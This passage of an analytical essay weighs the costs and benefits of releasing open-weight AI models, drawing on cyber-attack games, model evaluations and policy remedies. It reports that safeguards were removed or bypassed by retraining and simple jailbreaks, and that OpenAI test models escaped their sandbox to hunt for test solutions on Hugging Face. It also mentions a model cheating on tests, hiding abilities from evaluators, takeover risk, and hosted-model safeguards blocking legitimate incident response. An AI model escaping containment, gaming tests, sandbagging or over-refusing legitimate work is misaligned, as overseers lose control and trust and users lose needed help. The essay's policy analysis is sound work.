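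Nobody seems to have measured *a* for any real model, and it surely differs between dangers. Browser flaws may lose their value within weeks, while a hospital may keep vulnerable equipment for a decade. No repair stops an old image model from producing a fake sexual picture of a real person. Biological knowledge stays accurate, so any decline in that danger must come from outside the model, such as from the stricter screening of DNA orders that the Centre for Future Generations recommends.

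Released weights can become more dangerous over time. Cheaper hardware lets more people run them, new software can give an old model new abilities, and society may come to depend on systems that the model can attack. But a capability that is alarming when only one model has it may pose little threat once defenders have had much better models for several years. Irreversibility matters most when the harm would be severe soon after release or when defences improve slowly.

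### Safeguards built into the weights

Because a developer can't correct a model after publishing it, researchers have tried to build protection into the weights. The usual safeguards train a finished model to refuse harmful requests or suppress dangerous knowledge, but retraining can remove them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that even the best methods for making a model forget such knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights.

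A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, some on all the data and others on a version without texts related to dangerous biology. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small AI model reviewed some of them to keep the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents used in the main phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

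O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with exam questions on biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. The filtered models did much worse than the others on these questions and about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extended the idea to models that learn from protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but not at other tasks, and the effect was stronger in larger models. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by actively suppressing a subject throughout training, using medical texts as a harmless substitute for dangerous ones. An attacker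 then needed over 20 times as much text as with filtering alone to restore the missing knowledge.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines the models of O'Brien and colleagues and questions whether filtering causes their resistance. How fast a model learns something depends on how its weights are arranged as well as on what it has already learned. The paper reports that a low-compute change to the arrangement gives an unfiltered model similar apparent resistance, and concludes that filtering itself may add little or none. The question remains open, but if the paper is right, a developer could mistake a model that is awkward to retrain for one that is safe to publish.

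O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that both supplied such information and retrained the model. Their models had 6.9 billion weights, about one four-hundredth as many as Kimi K3, and larger models may be better at working out what the filter removed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls filtering one of the most durable defences available, but notes that researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities.

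According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best when developers remove a whole field of science, and less well against narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. One attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering may be hard to use against cyberattacks, because a model that can't recognise a security hole can't help to repair one. A model that knows nothing about viruses is likewise less useful to vaccine developers, so filtering removes some of the benefits of release along with the harm.

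Casper and colleagues expect that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, and think the realistic aim is to make this expensive. Such a safeguard could still change the decision about whether to publish. If it reduced the harm in the two-period example from 70 to 55, publishing now would be worth 9, slightly more than waiting without hosted access. For publishing now to compete with waiting while offering hosted access, which is worth 12, the safeguard would have to reduce the harm to 40. It would also have to keep working for years. A company that hosts a model can strengthen its filters whenever someone gets past them, but it can't improve a safeguard in weights it has already published, and attackers have as long as they like to remove it.

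## Do attackers or defenders gain more from open weights?

A volunteer who maintains a program can use an open model to find and repair its security holes, and a criminal can use the same model to find those holes and break in. In the first section's notation, the repairs add to B, the benefit to others, and the break-ins add to H, the harm. The examples so far used invented values for both. The best evidence on the real values comes from computer security, where researchers can test models on realistic tasks. For biological weapons, there are mainly rough estimates.

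### When publication helps defenders

Security researchers faced a similar question long before AI. Publishing a flaw in a widely used program helps users protect themselves but also tells criminals where to attack. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe considered the same choice for AI research. As Commey summarises their argument, which side gains more depends partly on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and partly on whether defenders can absorb it and deploy a fix. Publishing a browser flaw may therefore help defenders if criminals already know about it and the browser's maker can release a fix within days. Publishing a better way to imitate voices on the telephone probably helps fraudsters more, because no software update stops people from being fooled.

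Software companies and researchers developed a custom called responsible disclosure to give defenders a head start. The person who finds a flaw tells the program's maker privately and usually waits 90 days before telling anyone else. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, argue that this works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, the maker repairs it before someone else finds it, and attackers need some time to work out the flaw from the repair. AI undermines all three conditions. Anyone with a capable model can search for flaws cheaply, and the time it takes to turn a published repair into an attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Landolt and colleagues conclude that defenders now need to get their head start from having a better model than the attackers.

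### A race over each software flaw

*The Oracle's Gambit* describes a game between a developer, an attacker and a defender. The developer moves first and decides when the other two get its new model. It can release the model to both at once, withhold it from both, or give it to the defender some weeks before the attacker.

The attacker and defender then race over each flaw, taking one action a week. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker has to find the flaw and build a working exploit. It can then attack every week, doing less damage as more users install the patch. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to identify the flaw.

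Each action succeeds with some probability κ (kappa) per week, so it takes 1/κ weeks on average, and a better model raises κ. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, Landolt and colleagues use 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for building an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping always takes one week. The average times are therefore

attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks,

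defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 = 10.2 weeks.

The table repeats this calculation with their figures for other models. It covers only one flaw and leaves out the attacker's option of studying the patch.

| Attacker's model | Defender's model | Weeks to a working exploit | Weeks to a shipped patch | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 | Defender, 4.6 weeks |
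| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 | Attacker, 1.5 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 | Attacker, 3.1 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | 11.7 | 10.2 | Defender, 1.5 weeks |

When both sides move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, both get faster, but the attacker's lead doubles. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, the defender usually finishes first. The full game gives a similar result. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become about a quarter more frequent and the defender's total loss falls only from 13.8 to 13.2 units. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the loss falls to 9.5.

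Landolt and colleagues say attackers have the advantage because they have fewer steps to complete. But by their own figures, the defender would have the advantage if both sides used GPT-4o. The attacker pulls ahead only with later models, because the ability to build exploits improved faster than the ability to write and test patches. Whether releasing a model to everyone favours attackers or defenders therefore depends on which of these skills the model improves most.

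Commey describes a similar change in the war in Ukraine. Cheap drones first helped Ukraine against a larger, better-equipped army. Once both armies had them, the advantage shrank, and cheap attacks forced defenders to pay for expensive countermeasures.

Landolt and colleagues solved the game 150 times for each of four pairs of successive models, varying the success rates slightly each time. Giving defenders early access was the best policy in 80% to 95% of these runs, depending on the pair. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was about 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two.

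### How far to trust the game

Nobody has measured how often a model completes one of these steps in a week. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, who read each model's test results and estimated its success rates. The 150 runs varied the rates by as much as the five experts disagreed. The 80% to 95% shows how the result responds to disagreement among five roles played by one model, not the probability that early access is the best policy. If GPT-5.1 overestimates how well AI writes patches, all five experts may make the same mistake.

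The game also assumes that the attacker can't get a comparable model until the developer allows it, but a rival may publish one first. In AISI's July study, open models trailed closed ones on cyberattacks by four to seven months, so a 168-day head start for defenders might end early. The cost of delay is another weak point, because Landolt and colleagues had no public data on it and tried a range of values. Some of their simplifications exaggerate the danger, such as assuming that the attacker cares only about doing damage, not about expense. They are publicly funded academics with no model to sell.

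In the game, "public release" means only that both sides have the model, so it covers both hosted and open-weight models. The game leaves out safeguards, which a provider could use to keep favouring defenders after launch. A developer that publishes weights loses most of that ability, so the period before publication matters more for an open-weight model.

Anthropic is one of two developers that have tried early access. It gave selected organisations Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used it to fix 271 flaws in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), puts the programme's total at more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

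Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, but for a much shorter time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. The weights followed about two weeks after the launch. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who believed no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights. Z.ai and Chinese security teams reported 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. By launch day they had publicly disclosed only 53, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, and were still notifying projects about the rest. If users need nine weeks to install a patch, as in the game, a two-week delay would have protected few of them. Z.ai's customers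 could also use the hosted model during those weeks, so the defenders' access was not fully exclusive.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The clearest case of an open model helping a defender is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, described in the first section. Closed models blocked the staff's investigation because, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains, their safeguards reacted to real attack commands in a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This also meant that the analysis sent none of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

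Hugging Face did not know at first that the intruder came from OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of its unreleased models with their refusals deliberately reduced, and the models escaped from the test environment to look for the test's solutions on Hugging Face's servers. In this case the attack came from closed models, and an open model helped the defence.

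The case shows that safeguards on hosted models can block legitimate work when it is most urgent. It doesn't show how often this happens, and Commey notes that measuring this would take matched trials of incident response. The case is also weak evidence for publishing the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was sufficient despite being months behind the frontier. A provider might have solved the problem by giving known security teams access with fewer restrictions, although the sensitive data would then have left the organization's own systems.

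Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it gains when people value them, but its conclusions were modest. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware and said the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". One reader asked whether a small company without expensive processors could do the same, and another replied that four small desktop AI computers would be enough to run GLM-5.2 for such work.

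### What cheaper models do for each side

AISI estimates that each attempt at a long simulated attack costs much less with an open model than with a closed one, but DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheapest model, didn't get as far as the others. AISI also made a fairer comparison, using the cost of short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open model | Cost per task | Closed price divided by open price |
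|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | 45 |

Open models are much cheaper for work they can do reliably. AISI is a government body and doesn't sell models, but it used advertised prices and didn't run the open models through their developers' own services, so the real costs may differ.

A lower price helps both sides, because a criminal can afford to attack more targets and a volunteer to check more code. The criminal may gain more, since one successful attempt among many can be enough, while the volunteer still has to confirm each flaw, repair it and persuade users to update. AISI's figures can't show which side gains more because they leave out the defender's repair costs and the attacker's other expenses.

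AISI also found that safeguards on the open models hardly interfered with its tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but usually did it when asked again. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 and, like AISI, placed it level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap further. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's results from a test of real flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 succeeded at only 4% of tasks, but Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had succeeded at none. In a further trial, a smaller version of the model combined two known flaws into a working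 attack for about $20, with 20 minutes of a person's attention.

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. They concluded that the release significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that the same capabilities can help defenders.

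The comparison of safeguards matters less than it seems for an open model, because people can alter the model to weaken them. Anthropic altered a copy of GLM-5.3 so that it refused less and kept most of its normal abilities, and others could do the same to an open model with stricter refusals. Better safeguards might still have stopped people who lack the skill to alter a model or find an altered copy.

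Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if customers and governments regard open ones as dangerous. Ahmed (2026) raised this point in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* when the company was about to go public, and added that running GLM-5.3 requires a lot of computing power. OpenAI has the same interest. Its president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with strong cyber skills three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai, whose business depends on people adopting its models, argued that open-source developers and small security teams need such tools.

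Tests by others support part of Anthropic's account. Irregular, an AI security company, gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage simulated attacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. It also reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, considered GLM-5.3 the strongest open model for cyber tasks but about four months behind the leading American models. The institute doesn't sell AI models, but the US government has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American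 ones.

Irregular separately tested how well GLM-5.3 finds flaws in open-source code. Code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, so the model may be worse at finding flaws in private software it has never seen. Irregular had observed the same memorization in closed models, so it affects the absolute scores more than the comparison between open and closed models.

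These tests show that an open model can do much of what Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more, because nobody gave the model to both sides and compared the results. The same skills produced the attacks in Anthropic's laboratory and the 2,436 reports to open-source projects.

### An estimate of deaths from biological weapons

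Defenders have less use for a model that helps people make biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make such weapons. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025) that open-weight models with this ability would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average.

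This is an expected value, so most years would bring few or no deaths and a rare pandemic would bring millions. Greenblatt compared the release with a world in which no such open models exist and closed models have good safeguards. He took COVID-19 as his example of a pandemic, with about 30 million deaths, and thought open models would raise the yearly chance of one like it by somewhat more than 0.1%. At exactly 0.1%, the expected toll is

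30,000,000 × 0.001 = 30,000 deaths a year.

Pandemics of that size would account for all 100,000 only if the added chance were about 0.33%. He also mentions deadlier pandemics and one attack inspiring others, which may account for the rest of his estimate. He called the figure very uncertain, mainly because it depends on how many moderately competent people want to commit such an attack. He valued the loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that releasing the weights, rather than hosting the same model, would bring other benefits of that size.

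Greenblatt nonetheless thought that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm. Researchers outside the AI companies could study and retrain them, which would help make later, much more powerful AI safe, and the public would become more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance that AI takes control from humans at about 30%, and expected AI takeover and related causes to kill about 20% of humanity on average.

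With those figures, even a small reduction in takeover risk would offset the deaths from open models. A fifth of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so reducing that expected toll by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, as many as would be lost to open models in a year. But if open weights made a takeover slightly more likely, for instance by helping more groups build powerful AI, they would add to the expected deaths instead. Greenblatt's conclusion therefore depends less on his estimate for bioweapons than on whether open weights reduce the risk of takeover at all, which he didn't measure.

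He did not recommend release, which he called "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He thought a company that released weights without an impartial body's decision would be acting unilaterally and aggressively. He also expected open weights to become harmful on balance once models could substantially speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or help design new biological weapons. Open models have improved a lot since he wrote, so these exceptions matter more now. He added that the benefits would be smaller if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

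### Objections to the estimate

One reader doubted that safety researchers use large open models much, having found little published safety research that used the weights of DeepSeek's biggest models. The reader said that most researchers work with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide most of the benefit by publishing only small models, which would take longer to become dangerous. Someone replied by citing research on a 70-billion-parameter model, but accepted that large open models might not matter. The objection matters to Greenblatt's case because he would consider the release harmful without the gains in safety research.

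Another reader argued that terrorists rarely try to do as much damage as possible, since there are many cheap ways to cause mass harm without biological weapons and such attacks hardly ever happen. Greenblatt agreed that this greatly reduces the risk but thought a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce the low probabilities he used. A different commenter thought 0.1% was too low and asked where it came from.

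Others thought Greenblatt had left out some harms. A pandemic might make governments worse at decisions just when they have to deal with advanced AI. A country such as North Korea, which probably can't build a leading model from scratch, could retrain an open one for dangerous purposes. An AI system might also hide its abilities during safety tests, and its developer might then release it without knowing how dangerous it was. One sceptic dismissed the discussion as self-serving because many people who warn about open models own shares in companies that sell closed ones. That is a fair reason to check Anthropic's claims, but financial interest doesn't explain much of Greenblatt's position, since he concluded that people worried about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against open-weight releases.

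### Records of actual harm

The strongest evidence of harm from open models concerns the sexual images described earlier, both synthetic images of child abuse and fake pictures of real people. The victims are identifiable, and the link to open weights is strong because users retrain the models to make these images.

The evidence for cyberattacks is much thinner. In June 2026 a security consultant told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. This shows that criminals were interested, but not that anyone was attacked. Some of the best-known cases involved closed models. OpenAI's own systems broke into Hugging Face, and OSS Malta's *AI-Fueled Cyberattack* discusses a campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Claude.

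Documented cases don't show that closed models cause more harm, because misuse of open models is harder to trace. Anthropic can see what its users do and publish a report when it catches hackers. When someone runs an open model on a private machine, no provider has a record, and investigators may never learn which model was involved. Hugging Face couldn't tell which model was involved until OpenAI came forward. If attackers used hosted and open models 100 times each, and investigators identified the model in 20 of the hosted cases but only two of the others, hosted models would appear ten times as dangerous in the public record.

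For biological weapons, a lack of recorded attacks would also be weak evidence about Greenblatt's estimate. If open models added a 1 in 300 chance of a pandemic each year, there would still be about a 97% chance of going ten years without such a pandemic. Anyone who waits for proof of harm before restricting these models will probably have to wait for a disaster.

### How quickly defenders can act

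In the game modeled in *The Oracle's Gambit*, the damage depends heavily on how fast users install a patch. Suppose attackers have a working exploit on the day the patch ships, and the share of protected users rises steadily to 100%. If that takes two weeks, attackers do as much damage as they would in 1.5 weeks against a target with no protection. If it takes nine weeks, the damage is equivalent to 5 unprotected weeks, and extending the formula to two years gives 52.5 weeks. Attackers also gain nothing from studying patches if all users install them within about two weeks.

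Open weights are therefore most likely to help defenders of software that updates itself, such as a browser. Its maker can use the same model as attackers to find flaws, and can protect most users soon after finding one. A hospital with old equipment may have to wait for a supplier to write a patch and then for a chance to switch the equipment off, so better tools for finding flaws help attackers sooner. More reports don't help much if nobody has time to deal with them. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the organisations at risk. According to Commey, it had begun to sort the reports, but the announcement gave no figures on how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

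People whose faces appear in fake sexual images can do little to defend themselves. A website can remove a picture, but others may already have copied it, and a better image model doesn't help the victim.

Defence against biological weapons is possible but slow. A model may help scientists design a vaccine within days, but they still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of people. Greenblatt thought that stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, including checks on customers, could remove most of the danger from amateurs. It would do less against models that can help invent new weapons. Screening also works only if DNA suppliers adopt it, and an open model cannot do that for them. If a developer publishes a model that can help people make biological weapons before suppliers adopt screening, an attacker can start using it the same day, while defenders may need months or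 years to put protections in place.

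## What could correct the problem, and what each remedy misses

No single remedy deals with all the causes of over-release and under-release. A vote can settle a disagreement about how much open capability the world should have, but it doesn't make a company pay for damage to strangers. Liability can do that, but it doesn't give a subscription business a reason to publish a useful model. Most remedies reach only developers who accept them or whose government enforces them.

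### Voting on the level

Weitzman proposed a voting rule for cases in which one party can set the level of a shared good for everyone. Raising the level would require a share θ of the votes, and lowering it would require 1 − θ. As before, θ is the loss from a unit of excess and 1 − θ the loss from a unit of shortfall. If θ is 3/4, three quarters of the voters must approve an increase, but one quarter can force a reduction.

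To see why this rule leads to the best level, suppose a share p of the voters want more. A small increase gains each of them 1 − θ per unit and costs everyone else θ. It does more good than harm if

p(1 − θ) > (1 − p)θ,

which simplifies to p > θ. The voters therefore approve an increase when the total gain exceeds the total loss. In the earlier example, five parties preferred levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the best level was 2. At level 1, four of the five would vote to move to 2. At level 2, only 60% want more and only 20% want less, so no proposal passes. The party that wants 10 has one vote like everybody else, however strongly it feels.

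Weitzman imagined a permanent international assembly with votes in proportion to population, an executive to penalise countries that disobeyed, and a court. He called the proposal naive. Countries have rarely accepted international votes as binding, and he had no good answer to why they would give up that much sovereignty. He still defended it as a concrete starting point, and thought the problem was easier to solve than cutting emissions because countries don't have to divide a huge cost among themselves.

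Only half of the rule would work for open weights. Voters could approve a more capable open model, but a quarter of them could not later bring the level down, because copies of the model would remain. Voters should therefore want a margin of safety before approving an increase. Restraint is also costly for AI developers, since a company that holds back may lose customers. The members would therefore have costs to share after all.

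### Pooling judgments

The natural remedy for developers who mean well but misjudge the danger is to combine their estimates before anyone acts. In the earlier example, four developers each decided alone, and at least one published a model with a true value of −1 in 50% of cases. If all four follow the average of their estimates, they publish it in only 2% of cases, because averaging halves the typical error. They also wrongly block a release worth +1 in only 2% of cases, compared with 16% for a lone developer.

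Averaging helps less when developers make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the group publishes the harmful model 10% of the time, compared with 37% when each developer decides alone. Adding more developers who use the same tests would lower that rate only slightly. Adding evaluators who use different methods would help more.

Developers can combine their estimates only if they share them. The Centre for Future Generations notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models about as capable as gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without presenting evaluations comparable to OpenAI's. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Meta published no assessment of its newest open models of 2025 against its own safety framework.

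Even with shared evidence, the most optimistic developer has to accept a decision it believes is wrong, and may lose money as a result. Government evaluators such as AISI and CAISI can provide a common estimate, but someone still needs the authority to act on it.

### Liability, insurance and taxes

When a developer ignores harm to others, economists usually recommend charging it for that harm through a Pigouvian tax, named after Arthur Pigou. Developer A in the first section published because its own result was +7, although society's was −20. A charge of 27, the uncounted harm minus the uncounted benefit, would lower A's result to −20, so A would keep the model hosted. For developer B, the same calculation gives a subsidy of 36, which would raise its result from −11 to +25.

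Liability makes companies pay through the courts after harm occurs. It works best when accidents are common enough to predict, small enough for the company to pay for and easy to trace. Suppose instead that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. A company with assets of $20 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $20 million a year, or 2% of the expected harm. If the disaster happens, the company goes bankrupt and the victims bear the remaining losses.

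Compulsory insurance would bring some of this cost forward, because the developer would have to pay a premium before publishing. But an insurer can also go bankrupt, and it has no record of past disasters to use in calculating the premium. A premium based on Greenblatt's estimate of the yearly loss from biological weapons, for instance, could vary tenfold. Governments face a similar problem with nuclear power, and many cap what a reactor's operator must pay.

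Liability also depends on tracing an attack to a particular model. If investigators can identify the model in only 2% of attacks that use open weights, even a very rich developer will pay for at most 2% of the harm. A court could multiply the damages by 50 to compensate, but that would make bankruptcy more likely and a mistaken identification ruinous. The developer could also blame whoever removed the safeguards.

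A fee at publication avoids both problems because the government collects it before anyone misuses the model. But the government would have to estimate the benefits and the harm in advance, with little more evidence than the developer has. For a model that might contribute to a pandemic, a fee at the top of the plausible range would amount to a ban. An American fee on Amazon also would not apply to Moonshot's releases from China.

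### Paying for openness

Subsidies can correct under-release. In the earlier pricing example, publication cost the developer $7 and was worth $12 to others, so any payment between those amounts would leave everyone better off, provided nobody misused the model. But a subsidy for every open model would also reward developer A, whose release did more harm than good, so the payment has to depend on what the particular model can do.

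A government could instead pay the developer $7 to sell hosted access at its running cost of $1. The same three firms would use the model and get the same $12 of benefits, and the developer could still block criminals. But customers would not have the privacy of running their own copy, and the developer could cut them off. A government would therefore do better to subsidize hosted access for models that are useful but dangerous, and publication for those whose misuse would do little damage.

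The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American AI companies an antitrust exemption if they publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. The companies want the exemption so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The institute concedes that the models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property, which it thinks leaves a narrow range. The exemption could also make it easier for the companies to avoid competing with one another.

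Governments could also help build open models. In November 2026, two committee chairs in the US House of Representatives recommended a national open-weight initiative with public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This would address companies' reluctance to pay for something rivals can use free, but it would not by itself stop anyone from publishing a dangerous model.

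### Rules that apply before release

A rule does the most good before a model is published, because nobody can recall the model afterwards. The staged and tiered releases described earlier widen access only as evidence of safety accumulates. The European Union's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, also focuses on safeguards and documentation before release, since developers can hardly monitor an open model after it.

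Such rules need a threshold to decide which models require scrutiny. China's draft export controls of October 2026 would require a licence to export a model's weights if training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, if the model has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

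Each threshold could miss a dangerous model or include a harmless one. By Epoch AI's estimates, no Chinese model published by late October had used more than about a fifth of the computing threshold. Four Chinese models exceeded the size threshold, including Kimi K3, but none came from Z.ai, even though its GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model for cyberattacks. A developer can also train a slightly smaller model to stay below the size limit. The ranking could include GLM-5.3, but ranking organisations often disagree, and a list based on usage could include a popular model with no dangerous abilities.

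A threshold based on tests of dangerous abilities measures danger more directly than one based on parameter count. For an open model, the tests have to include versions retrained to cause harm, as OpenAI's did for gpt-oss. Such tests cost more than counting parameters, and they can miss dangers that the testers haven't thought of.

### How developers respond to a rule on openness

Some laws favour open models. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, exempts open-source models from certain documentation duties unless it classifies them as posing systemic risks. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer would respond to a penalty for being less open than the law required.

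In their model, the developer chooses an openness level ω between 0 (fully closed) and 1 (fully open). Another firm then adapts the AI system for a special purpose, and the two share the revenue. Let a be the system's performance, δ the developer's share of revenue when closed, ε its reputational gain from being open and c the cost of hosting. If the adapting firm's improvements are small, the developer's payoff is

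a × [εω + δ(1 − ω) − ω − c(1 − ω)],

minus the penalty if ω is below the required level. The −ω stands for the expense of documenting and releasing an open system. The table uses illustrative values, with a at 1, δ at 0.8, ε at 0.15 and c at 0.01.

| Required openness | Penalty | Payoff if closed | Payoff if it complies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.13 | Stays closed and pays |
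| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.13 | Opens to 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.09 | −0.19 | Stays closed and pays |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.19 | Withdraws the product |

A stricter requirement can therefore produce less openness. If the law requires 0.6 instead of 0.4 and leaves the penalty at 0.7, the developer stops complying. If the penalty rises as well, nobody gets the product. The penalty needed to change the developer's decision also grows with performance, a. At a required openness of 0.4, it is about 0.66 when a is 1 and five times as much when a is 5.

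Qiu and colleagues find that a well-chosen rule can leave both firms better off when the system is weak, because the adapting firm improves it a lot. When the system is strong, openness mainly moves money from the developer to the adapting firm. They leave out safety, so a rule that succeeds in their model could still force a developer to publish a dangerous system. Opening the strongest systems, where that danger is greatest, would also take the largest penalties.

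### Anthropic's position and the charge of self-interest

Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, rather than a ban on open weights. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether the model follows its developers' intentions. Amodei argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the criminals who misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would also restrict chip sales to China and act against large-scale distillation.

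The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of talking down open models to protect itself from cheaper competition. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI signed the July letter and Anthropic did not, although all three depend on the same business model. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied in August that people were presenting a false choice between regulation that helps big companies and the wide distribution of AI through open models.

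The charge doesn't settle whether the proposal is sound, since the tests would apply to Anthropic too. But the tests could affect open developers much more. A company with a hosted model can pass by adding filters and monitoring its users. If an open model must remain safe even after determined users have removed its safeguards, it's possible that no capable open model would pass, and the test would then ban open release above a certain capability. Amodei says that testing should determine how much extra risk openness brings, and points to research on safer ways of training open models. The effect on open developers therefore depends heavily on who sets the passing standard.

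### One developer outside the agreement

A test doesn't affect developers who aren't required to take it, however well it is designed. If every member of an agreement stops publishing model weights, the best open model will be the best one released by a developer outside the agreement.

On Raschka's scores as of December 2026, if only American companies stopped publishing their models, the best open-model score would stay at 337, held by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If only Chinese companies had held back, it would be 323, held by Amazon's Ergo, assuming no other non-Chinese open model scores higher. The first closed model to match Ergo appeared about 12 weeks before the first to match Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Chinese restraint would have set open models back by about 12 weeks of frontier progress.

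An agreement therefore mostly delays open release, and the length of the delay depends on how far developers outside the agreement lag behind. It can also make publishing more profitable for those developers, because customers who want a model they can download will turn to whoever still publishes one.

### What American export controls can reach

The US government can act quickly against a hosted model. Its June 2026 order to Anthropic required a licence only to give foreigners access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, but later that month Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions, according to National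 Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

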